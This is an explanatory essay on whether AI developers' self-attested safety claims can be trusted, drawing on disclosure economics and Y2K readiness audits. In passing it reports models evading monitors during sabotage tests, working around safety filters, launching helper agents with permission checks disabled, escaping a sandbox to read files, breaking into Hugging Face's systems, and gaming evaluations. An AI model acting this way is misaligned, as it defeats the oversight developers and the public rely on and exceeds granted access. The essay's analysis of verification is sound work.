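# How reliable are AI developers' own claims of safety readiness?

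## What do AI developers claim about their own safety preparations?

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. These developers publicly list the dangerous abilities they test for, report what the tests found, describe how they stop a model from helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and set out what they would do if something went wrong. Outsiders can check only a little of this and must decide how far to believe the rest. The same problem arose when companies vouched that their own computers were ready for the year 2000, and it still arises in the many industries where firms certify their own products and practices.

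A readiness claim is an organisation's statement that it is prepared for a stated danger or duty, such as a hospital's announcement that its generators will carry it through a power cut. The claim is a self-attestation when the organisation is describing itself and can publish the claim without an outside check. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* is a form on which developers answer questions about their own practices. One developer, asked whether it uses incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to help identify risks, answered only "yes". The answer may well be correct, but readers can't verify it from that word alone.

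AI developers sometimes report unfavorable findings about their own models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released on 3 September with the model GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told the model to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

### Five kinds of claim

Developers' documents contain promises about future conduct, reported test results, claims that safeguards are sufficient, claims about security and containment, and claims about the ability to respond to an incident. A safeguard is a measure to prevent misuse or theft of a model, or harmful behaviour by it. These claims are best assessed separately because each requires different evidence.

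In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May, the company promises that if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level, it will not deploy the model until further measures reduce that risk. OpenAI itself decides what level is acceptable and reviews the framework at least once a year, and it "may" ask outside experts for input. Nobody could have verified the promise when it was published, because it concerns OpenAI's later conduct.

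Promises also differ in how much an outsider can check. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI writes that structured safety documentation "should be required" before certain training runs continue, but treats the most rigorous form of such documentation as an aspiration, which commits it to rather little. The same month, it made a promise with deadlines. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI will publish incidents of model misbehaviour within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Even then, outsiders can see when an incident was published, but they cannot see when an employee flagged it or why it was put on a slower track unless OpenAI adds those details.

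A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model, consists mostly of test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's own monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or launching helper agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic puts such cases at fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The company states that it also ran most of the card's evaluations in-house, but outside testers ran some. The independent evaluator METR tested whether the model could dangerously speed up AI research, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with the company's rating of that risk as low. Another outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) to read files outside it, an incident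 that Anthropic rated as low in severity.

A developer that calls its safeguards sufficient is making a judgement that goes beyond its test results. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its evidence included a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model past its restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether it is acceptable that Astra did not refuse the other 8.5% depends on how much the other layers of safeguards catch, who is likely to try, and how bad a single success would be. Outsiders examined parts of the evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on tests of the model's behaviour by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a private evaluator.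 OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, though such tests can inform that decision.

OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it encrypts the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would want) and runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. Security and containment claims like these have the most formal outside checking. OpenAI cites SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an auditor examines whether a company's security controls operated over a period of time, and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Both largely verify that the right steps were followed rather than test whether the system holds under attack. OpenAI also lists red teaming and penetration testing, in which people play the attacker, but it does not specify which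 controls outsiders attacked or what they found.

The same document gives less detail about incident response. It summarises OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan in about two pages: staff detect a possible incident, judge its severity, look for the root cause, contain the damage and work out whether the law requires a report. The company also claims round-the-clock response (written as "27/7/365", presumably a slip). It names no outsider who has watched a drill. A later OpenAI statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), makes a more specific claim, which an outsider with access could test. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI has a mechanism for its research workloads that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

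### How a safety framework works

Many of these claims refer to a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good one to examine because the company has since described in some detail how it applied the policy to Astra.

OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route to such harm with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on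 hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and treats scores that reach a preset level as a sign that the model may have crossed a threshold. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to measure what a determined attacker could get out of it. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper investigation. The scores do not bind the group, which makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgement.

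OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra had seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser component, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold.

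The framework requires safeguards before release for models that reach the High threshold, and during development as well for those that reach Critical. OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the harm could occur, matches each to a safeguard, and estimates how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. For Critical capabilities, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has itself specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the whole framework. By its own account, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks that summer after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It restarted a large training run on 28 August under new security requirements.

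The last step is the decision to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outsiders may take part, but the procedure doesn't require it. If OpenAI judges that a model warrants deeper testing, it will work with third-party evaluators "when available and feasible". OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

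Astra went on sale on 3 September. By mid-November OpenAI's own ratings had put two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

### Who publishes frameworks, and what the Seoul commitments asked

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published safety framework as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the frameworks. Nine include conditions for calling off a release, and eight include conditions for halting development; Cohere's has neither. Only seven companies say they intend to draw out a model's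 full capabilities during testing, and without that effort a reassuring result may only reflect weak testing.

Most of these frameworks go back to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced at the summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed up at once and four more later. They agreed to assess the risks of their models before release and, where appropriate, during training. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how they would stay below those thresholds. If they could not stay below them, they would not develop or deploy the model. Each company was to publish a framework covering all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

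The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and they were weaker on outside checking than on other points. A signatory had to explain what part outsiders played, if any, in assessing its risks and its adherence to its framework, but it did not have to involve them. Signatories could also report on their own progress, as OpenAI (2025) did in an update published just before the Paris summit. Some of the voluntary practices have since become legal requirements. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to satisfy a Californian statute, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still found in the *International AI Safety Report* that most risk-management initiatives were voluntary.

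### Four tests of reliability

"Reliable" can mean several things here, and a claim may be reliable in one sense and useless in another.

The simplest test of a safety claim is whether it is true, for example whether OpenAI runs its models in sandboxes with restricted connections. But a company can describe its defences accurately in May and have a gap in them by July.

A developer's claim may be true but come with no evidence, as with the one-word answer on the OECD's form. Outsiders would like verification, meaning a check by someone other than the people who made the claim, using evidence those people did not select. Close reading falls short of this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through system cards section by section, most recently in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Such a reader can catch contradictions and omissions, but works mainly from what the developer chose to publish.

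A safety claim can also be true and well supported but fail to cover the most important dangers. OpenAI's two frameworks set very different thresholds for harm. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets the threshold at a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI was using the *Preparedness Framework* when it wrote that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, so its statement doesn't cover an attack that kills two hundred people, though OpenAI notes that the safeguards also address many lesser harms.

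The hardest test of a safety claim is whether it predicts performance when the danger arrives. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a simulation with planted targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that these figures describe behaviour in tests without the usual cyber safeguards, not in normal use. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

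## When does a claim of readiness tell an outsider anything?

A claim of readiness is informative only if unprepared organisations are less likely to make it than prepared ones. If every hospital says its generators will keep it running during a power cut, a patient learns nothing from any one hospital's claim, even though many of the hospitals may be right.

### How far a claim should raise confidence

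Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a claim should change an outsider's mind. In the formula, P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given":

P(ready | claim) = P(claim | ready) × P(ready) ÷ ( P(claim | ready) × P(ready) + P(claim | unready) × P(unready) )

Suppose 500 of 1,000 firms are ready. All 500 claim readiness, and so do 450 (90%) of the unready firms. Of the 950 firms that claim readiness, 500 are ready, so hearing the claim should raise a customer's confidence that a firm is ready from 50% to about 53%. Silence would be much more informative, because all 50 silent firms are unready.

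Now suppose an outside check stops 80% of the false claims and none of the true ones. That leaves 90 false claims alongside the 500 true ones, and the customer's confidence rises to about 85%. The check helps only because it stops false claims more often than true ones. An inspector who blocked four in five claims at random would leave 100 true claims and 90 false ones, and the customer's confidence would return to 53%.

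The result also depends on the share of firms that are ready to begin with. If only 10% are ready, an unchecked claim raises confidence in a firm's readiness to about 11%, and passing the same check raises it to only 38%. For AI developers, this share is largely guesswork, because there are about a dozen companies and few past emergencies from which to estimate it.

These results depend on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a ready firm makes the claim divided by the probability that an unready one does. The check raises it from about 1.1 to 5.6. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) used such ratios to define a signal as good news about quality if it becomes more probable as quality rises, and as neutral if it is equally probable at every level. One of Milgrom's examples is a period in which a system runs without failing. For a defence against rare events, this is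 weak good news, because even a poor defence will go most years without failing.

### When a false claim pays

Some unready firms know that they are unready and claim otherwise because they expect to profit. If a firm cares only about money, a false claim pays when

gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a false claim of readiness would win a company $100 million of business and has a 10% chance of being detected. The penalty would have to be at least $1 billion to make lying unprofitable. If the chance of detection were 50%, a penalty of $200 million would be enough, and at 1% it would take $10 billion. Since a company cannot pay more than it owns, better detection is sometimes the only way to deter lying.

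This simple version lets the liar keep the $100 million even when caught. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which models a party that may mislead an auditor to get a forbidden action accepted, assumes that a liar who is caught also loses the gain. Under that assumption, a penalty of $900 million is enough. The penalty in the simple version can also fall from $1 billion to $700 million if convincing false evidence costs $30 million more to produce than true evidence, because the liar then gains only $70 million.

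*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) builds the same trade-off into an insurance contract. A company that runs an AI agent declares which type of model the agent uses. After many runs, the insurer compares the agent's record with the record expected of that type and charges a penalty if they don't match. For each possible declaration, the paper derives the smallest penalty that makes honesty at least as profitable as lying. But the insurer needs those runs, and a company preparing for an emergency that has never happened can't supply them.

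### Claims that cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender can say anything, true or false, without direct penalty. In *Lecture 4* of a graduate game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) points out that such messages can be uninformative when the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. Suppose a regulator will approve any firm that says it is "fully prepared". Unready firms will then say so too, and the regulator should ignore the phrase. An outsider should likewise give no weight to a developer's claim that its safeguards are sufficient if the developer offers no evidence and wants to release its model whether or not the claim is true.

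Cheap talk can convey something if the two sides' interests partly overlap. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the sender then reports, in effect, only a broad range in which the truth lies. Suppose a firm's readiness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the firm wants a regulator to believe it is 10 points higher than it is. The regulator can't trust an exact score, because the firm would add 10 points. In Wolitzky's worked version of the model, where each side's loss grows with the square of the error, the firm can credibly say only whether its readiness is above or below 30.

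The regulator takes "below 30" to mean about 15 and "above 30" to mean about 65. A firm at exactly 30 wants the regulator to believe 40, which is midway between those estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Firms above 30 prefer the higher message and firms below 30 prefer the lower one, so neither group gains by lying. The regulator can therefore believe a firm that says "above 30", but the firm's true score could be anything from 31 to 100. If the firm wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the regulator can't learn even this much from its message.

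A developer's admission of a problem is easier to believe than its claim to be ready. Wolitzky notes that someone who wants to look good can credibly admit to being in the worst possible state, because they have no motive to make that up. OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor is credible for much the same reason.

Comparisons can also be informative. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods, earns the same from either and tells the buyer which is better. The chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds, even though the seller would say anything to get one. By the same logic, a developer might credibly say that its defences against theft are weaker than its defences against misuse, but only if it doesn't care which defences outsiders think are weaker. Wolitzky doubts how well such results hold up if the speaker has even a slight preference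 of its own.

### Why silence should be bad news

Firms can fake most real-world claims, but doing so takes effort or carries risk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to disclosures in which a firm may withhold information but cannot lie. When a firm cannot lie, outsiders can treat its silence as evidence.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, or may say "at least six", but may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a seller who says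 nothing must have an empty box. Because buyers assume the worst that is consistent with the statement, the seller does best to disclose the exact number.

Economists call this process unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will assume that a silent student has an average of 2.9, the midpoint of the rest. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing their grades. The average of the remaining silent students drops to 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 reveal theirs too, and so on until only the worst student has nothing to gain from disclosure.

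This argument depends on conditions that AI developers often don't meet. If it worked for AI safety, outsiders could treat every gap in a system card as a failure, developers would hurry to fill the gaps, and there would be little need to force them to disclose anything.

First, the disclosure has to be verifiable. Grossman contrasts the count of apples with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is hard to check because "best" is too vague. OpenAI's statement that Astra's safeguards are sufficient is closer to the doctor's claim than to the count of apples, although some of the test results behind it are countable. Outsiders would also need access to the systems. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the details of how developers build, evaluate and safeguard their most capable systems remain largely opaque to outsiders.

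Being able to check each reported fact may not be enough, because the developer chooses which facts to report. Milgrom proved the unravelling result for a salesman who may conceal data but not misreport them, and acknowledged that the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also found that when the buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts, the salesman will report the most favourable ones. If a developer runs 20 comparable tests and its readers can take in only five, it will publish the best five. Readers can infer that the other 15 went no better than the worst of those five only if they know there were 20 tests, and even then they can't tell how much worse the others went.

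Disclosure may also be costly. A company has to pay to prove its claims, and it may give away trade secrets. A developer that explains exactly how its filters work may help attackers get around them. In the costly disclosure model that Smith describes, only firms with sufficiently good news disclose. In the student example, a cost equivalent to 0.3 grade points would lead everyone below 2.6 to keep quiet. Employers would correctly estimate the silent students' average at 2.3, but they couldn't tell a 2.5 from a 2.0. If the cost reached a full grade point, nobody would disclose.

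A firm may also not know how ready it is. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. One answer, as Smith explains it, is that investors can't tell a manager who has bad news from one who has no news and can't prove it. Managers with no news are average as a group, so their presence among the silent raises investors' opinion of everyone who stays silent.

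Suppose 20% of the students don't know their grades. Those who know their grades and have less than about 2.62 will then stay quiet, and employers will assume the silent students average 2.62. The students who are deliberately hiding their grades average only 2.31, so the students who don't know theirs make them look better than they are. The more students there are who don't know their grades, the more bad grades stay hidden. Inconclusive tests have a similar effect. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller who announces good test results and says nothing about bad ones, so buyers can't tell whether an unreported test was bad or inconclusive.

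Finally, readers have to be suspicious enough of what a claim leaves out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. The senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and they withheld more when they expected to benefit more from silence. Outsiders seldom get such feedback on readiness claims, because the emergency that would test a claim may not come for years.

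In practice, companies volunteer some bad news. Smith cites research finding that managers issue unfavourable forecasts more often than these models can explain, and suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for staying quiet. Developers may have similar motives for reporting that their models misbehaved. But a developer that admits to some failures may still be withholding others, and outsiders are more likely to overlook what it withholds if it has a reputation for candour.

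### Lying and being wrong

An organisation can sincerely make a false claim. The incentive condition does not apply to such a claim, because a firm that believes it is ready does not expect to be punished for lying.

If 150 of the 450 unready firms that claimed readiness were lying and 300 were mistaken, a penalty that deterred every liar would leave 500 true claims and 300 false ones. A customer could then be only about 63% confident that a firm claiming readiness was ready. Investigators who compared the firms' public claims with their internal emails would also miss the 300 mistaken firms. Cutting the power to see whether the generators start could catch both kinds of false claim.

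Firms that are mistaken about their readiness would discover the problem if they tested themselves properly, but each would then have to choose between admitting it and lying. Self-testing therefore works best together with a credible penalty for deceit. The penalty alone may discourage testing, since a firm that doesn't test has nothing to conceal. This is a concern with developers that don't commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities in testing. Even a developer that tries hard to do so may be mistaken if the model can tell a test from real use.

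In a large organisation, deceit and ignorance can also combine to produce a false statement. An engineer under pressure might report that a repair is finished when it isn't, a manager might pass the report on in good faith, and the chief executive might then sincerely announce that the company is ready. Ignorance and pressure both contributed to the Pentagon's false Y2K reports. Penalising chief executives for lying would not prevent such false statements unless it also led companies to check their staff's reports.

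Grossman's work on warranties suggests one way to address both dishonest and mistaken claims, although it assumes a seller who knows the product's quality. When quality is too hard to verify, a seller can promise to pay if something visible goes wrong, as when a manufacturer guarantees a car against breakdown. The manufacturer owes the money whether it lied about the car or misjudged it, so it has a reason to find out how good the car is. The promise is worth much less if the failure is hard to trace to the seller, or if the damage exceeds what the seller could pay.

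## How accurate were Y2K readiness reports when someone checked them?

Many older computer systems stored the year as two digits, so 2000 would be "00". A program that read "00" as 1900 could miscalculate ages, payments and schedules, or stop working. A system was Y2K compliant if it could correctly process dates after 31 December 1999.

Organisations supplied almost all the information about their own Y2K readiness. The fault could be in any program, microchip or incoming data file, and outsiders rarely had the access to look for it. There was also too much to inspect, since the US Defense Department alone used about 28,000 information systems, according to *The Year 2000 Technology Challenge at the Department of Defense* (Lieberman, 1999). From May 1997, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required federal agencies to report every quarter how many of their critical systems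 were compliant. The Defense and Commerce Departments compiled their reports from what their own branches told them. Private companies usually reported on themselves by filling in surveys.

*Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, an early 1999 report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that self-reporting had produced unreliable assessments of most industry sectors. It compared self-reporting to letting students grade their own tests. Neither the public nor the committee could see the results of many surveys. The reasons companies most often gave for disclosing so little were fear of lawsuits and of losing ground to competitors, though Congress had by then passed a law to protect Y2K statements made in good faith.

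The committee still had to rely on self-reported figures for much of its assessment. For example, it repeated an industry body's estimate that only about half of electric utilities had finished their repairs by December 1998. Banks were an exception because federal regulators rated them, and had rated 95% satisfactory. The committee also credited the federal government for publishing its progress reports to OMB. Auditors who checked some of those reports at the Defense and Commerce Departments found little support for many of the claims.

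### The Pentagon's 430 systems

In November 1997 the Pentagon reported that 430 of its mission-critical systems were Y2K compliant. The department's own inspector general published an audit of that claim in June 1998 (report 98-147), but press accounts differ on its main finding. Nextgov's *DOD reports more systems need Y2K fix* (1998) reported that 25% of the 430 systems were actually compliant. Route Fifty's *IG* (1999) reported that the Pentagon had tested 25% of them before certifying them.

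Lieberman, who ran audits for the inspector general's office, used the figure differently when he told Congress that the Pentagon's branches had certified only 109 of the 430 systems, or 25.3%. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1998) gives the same number as an estimate of how many systems the branches had "appropriately certified as compliant". It was an estimate because the auditors had looked at a sample of the 430, according to Nextgov.

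The Pentagon had therefore claimed that the other 321 systems were compliant without completing the procedure that was supposed to support the claim. This was a serious reporting failure, but it doesn't show how many of the 321 would have broken down. Some may have needed no repair, and others may have been repaired properly but had incomplete paperwork. A certificate also didn't guarantee that a system worked.

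One submarine system illustrates both points. The Department of Defense Inspector General, in *Year 2000 Status of the Combat Control System Mark 2 Block 1* (1999), examined the equipment that submarine crews use to track targets and control torpedoes and missiles. The Naval Sea Systems Command certified it on 31 October 1997, using its own one-page checklist, which was much less thorough than the Pentagon's. The command indicated on the checklist that every data connection to other systems had been reviewed, corrected if necessary and shown to work. But a test plan from November 1998 listed three connected systems with Y2K problems that engineers were still repairing.

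The command could not show that anyone had tested the submarine system's handling of dates before certifying it. The test results it eventually produced were dated January 1999. Navy engineers who did not work on the system had run it twice in a laboratory and once aboard a ship, moving its clocks forward to critical dates. The inspector general's engineer judged the tests adequate. The evidence suggests that the certificate was wrong about the connections when the Navy issued it, but by 1999 the system appeared ready.

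This finding covered only one system. The same command had certified 127 other critical systems by September 1998, and the auditors worried that it had certified some of those too early as well. The Navy's chief information officer replied that they did not need recertifying because the command had tested extensively. The auditors did not think this answered their concern. They had found no adequate assurance that other project managers had finished testing their systems, before or after certification, and they asked the Navy to check.

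Congress had by this time required the inspector general to audit a selection of certified systems. One of these systems tracked weapons covered by arms control treaties to help the United States comply with them. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Year 2000 Status of the Compliance Monitoring and Tracking System* (1999), published eight weeks before the deadline, reports that the agency in charge had recognised only one connection to another system. Auditors found more by reading the system's documentation and talking to contractors. The agency then supplied agreements covering the extra connections and evidence from tests it had partly repeated in September to obtain printouts.

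That was enough for the auditors to conclude that the system would work in 2000. But they accepted the programme manager's signed statement that there were no more connections. Even this fairly thorough outside check therefore relied partly on the word of the organisation being audited, which had already got the same question wrong.

### Why Pentagon managers claimed too much

One of the main explanations Pentagon officials gave for the false reports was that managers did not know what "compliant" meant. Lieberman told Nextgov that officials had not realised the term required testing, so many of them counted untested systems as compliant. Some units also certified systems based on statements from other organisations, without checking them.

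The Defense Special Weapons Agency, which managed and tested the nuclear stockpile, had classified 13 systems as ready after testing three. Its acting director, George Ullrich, agreed with the auditors' findings but pointed out that the first version of the Pentagon's Y2K plan had not required tests. Route Fifty reported that he wrote that systems "could be self-certified with the aid of a checklist". By that standard his agency had followed the rules, but anyone outside the Pentagon who read that a nuclear weapons system was "ready" would have assumed it had been tested.

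The other explanation was fear. Bill Curtis, the Pentagon's special assistant for Y2K, said pressure from the top was so strong that managers worried about reporting anything other than compliance by the December 1998 target. "That's because we 'shot' the messengers," he told Nextgov. Lieberman said managers had also seen the exercise as a "reporting drill" and thought nobody would care about the numbers.

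By September 1998, 74 audits and inspections had identified inaccurate status reports, and the Department of Defense Inspector General found that in virtually all cases the reports were too optimistic. These optimistic errors are not proof of dishonesty, because a manager who believes that a system can be compliant without a test will overstate readiness in good faith. The 74 audits also do not give an error rate for the whole department, because the auditors concentrated on the areas they thought most at risk.

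Some reports were misleading even though their figures were correct. Lieberman described status reports showing that 60% of the operating software products for the Pentagon's large mainframe computers were compliant. The reports omitted that none of the complete mainframe environments, or "domains", was compliant. One agency and several design offices were each responsible for fixing parts of a domain, and they had not coordinated well.

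Reporting was much better for a group of 14 smaller computer systems. Auditors found that managers had appropriately reported the status of every critical system in the group, mainly because a single manager was responsible for all the main parts of each system. Army and Air Force rules also required a separate report on each part. The comparison is small and the two groups differed in other ways, but it fits the pattern described earlier, in which statements become less reliable as they pass between people who each know only part of the truth.

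### What changed after the audit

The June 1998 audit "caused such a stink", Curtis said, that the Pentagon went back and required dual certifications. According to Lieberman, the Pentagon also began to require independent tests and contingency plans for all its critical systems, rewrote its guidance on certification, and set up a database with a target date for each stage of each repair. Most senior commanders had treated Y2K as a matter for technicians until August, when the secretary of defense, William Cohen, declared progress insufficient and made them accountable for it.

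The next quarterly report showed that the number of critical Pentagon systems that would miss OMB's March 1999 deadline had risen from 34 in May to 69 in August, and the number at least two months behind schedule had risen from nine to 51. Officials told Nextgov that the increases were partly due to a new "candor and openness". If so, some of the apparent deterioration came from more honest reporting, and the trend in the Pentagon's own figures would have misled an outsider about its progress.

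Well-informed people disagreed about whether to believe the new numbers in the August report. John Koskinen, who led the president's Y2K council, said he was confident they were accurate. Olga Grkavac of the Information Technology Association of America, a trade group, said there was "just no way to verify the numbers". Both were speaking only weeks after the Pentagon had begun to tighten its rules.

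The reported share of compliant systems then rose quickly. In August 1998 the Pentagon counted 1,236 compliant systems out of 2,965 critical ones, or 42%. By February 1999, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Summary of DoD Year 2000 Audit and Inspection Reports II* (1999), it counted 1,670 out of 2,306 active ones, or 72%. The number of compliant systems had grown by 434, but the total had also shrunk by 659. The February count was only 56% of the August total. A system can be taken off the list for good reasons, for instance because it has been replaced or was never critical. Still, someone who saw only the two percentages would have overestimated how many more systems had become compliant.

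In April 1999, the Department of Defense Inspector General published *Guidance for the DoD Year 2000 Quarterly Report*, a follow-up audit of the Pentagon's quarterly reports. The auditors found that the November 1998 report had left out at least three of the department's branches, including the Defense Special Weapons Agency, and at least 21 critical systems. The February 1999 report included all three branches in some form, but they found 40 discrepancies in it. Pentagon staff attributed 36 of them to mistakes made while hurriedly compiling the figures by hand, and the other four looked like rounding. The auditors concluded that the remaining errors were too few and too small to distort the overall picture.

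This was real progress, but the follow-up audit was narrower than the 1998 one. The auditors compared the report the Pentagon sent to OMB with those its branches had sent in. They did not test the systems or go through the certificates. Their result therefore shows that the Pentagon was passing on its branches' claims fairly faithfully, but not whether those claims were true.

Other audits gave some reason to think that the claims themselves had improved. Of 142 audit and inspection reports issued between August 1997 and December 1998, 79 (56%) discussed problems with reporting. In a partly overlapping set of 43 from October 1998 to February 1999, only ten (23%) did. The Department of Defense Inspector General warned against reading much into such comparisons, since the aims and scope of the audits may have differed. Auditors also found individual successes, such as complete certification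 forms for the compliant systems at all three Army test ranges they visited.

Lieberman told Congress in March 1999 that no assessment of the Pentagon's overall progress could be entirely credible until many more test results were in. He expected the tests to turn up faults that nobody had noticed, and said that if they didn't, people might reasonably question how rigorous the tests had been. Managers were used to seeking perfect scores, but Lieberman wanted them to count a test as a success if it found unrepaired code, nearly the opposite of what the Pentagon had been rewarding a year earlier.

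### Commerce's 14 systems

The Commerce Department reported in November 1998 that 367 of its 458 critical systems (80%) were compliant. Its inspector general had been examining a sample of the systems behind such claims. The inspector general's *Department Is Working to Improve Accuracy of Reporting Y2K Compliance Status* (1999) includes a verdict on each system in the sample, which makes it more useful than most of the Pentagon audits for judging individual claims.

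The inspectors first picked systems from the list behind the department's April 1998 report, choosing ones that the department had reported as compliant and that seemed most important to each bureau's work. They then confirmed or revised their choices with the bureaus' Y2K coordinators. Later they tried to concentrate on systems with significant Y2K problems. They ended up with 14 systems at seven of the department's 12 bureaus. For each one, they interviewed staff and reviewed how the bureau had found, fixed and tested for date faults. The inspectors acknowledged that reviewing this process could not prove that a system would work in 2000.

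The inspectors could not confirm that three of the 14 systems were compliant, mainly because the bureaus had not tested them thoroughly with dates from 2000 onward. Two were Census Bureau systems that made little use of years, so the risk of failure was low. The third was more worrying because it supported the control of sensitive exports and used dates extensively, and programmers had altered 75% of its modules. After the inspectors raised the matter, the bureau responsible for that system said it would test it more fully.

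The other 11 claims of compliance held up, but 10 of those systems had needed little or no repair, either because programmers had originally written them to handle the new century or because they barely used years. In one case the only repair was to widen the year on a printed report from two digits to four. All 14 systems came from a list of critical systems, but five were not critical. One system that a bureau had claimed was critical had not run since 1995.

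Only three of the 14 systems were both critical and heavily reliant on dates, the kind a Y2K programme should tackle first. One was the noncompliant export system. The inspectors accepted the other two as compliant, but only one had test documents to support the claim. Across the whole sample, eight systems had very little documentation of adequate testing, including five of the 11 that the inspectors judged compliant. In most cases, the technical staff who had worked on a system had simply declared it compliant themselves.

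The department's list was also incomplete. It left out some of the critical systems for the 2000 census and counted the critical systems for two satellite programmes as a single system. Two bureaus chose to report all their systems, critical or not. Counting easy systems and leaving out hard ones both made the department look further ahead than it was. A figure of "80% compliant" could mislead readers about how much of the important work was done, because the remaining fifth may have contained most of the difficult repairs.

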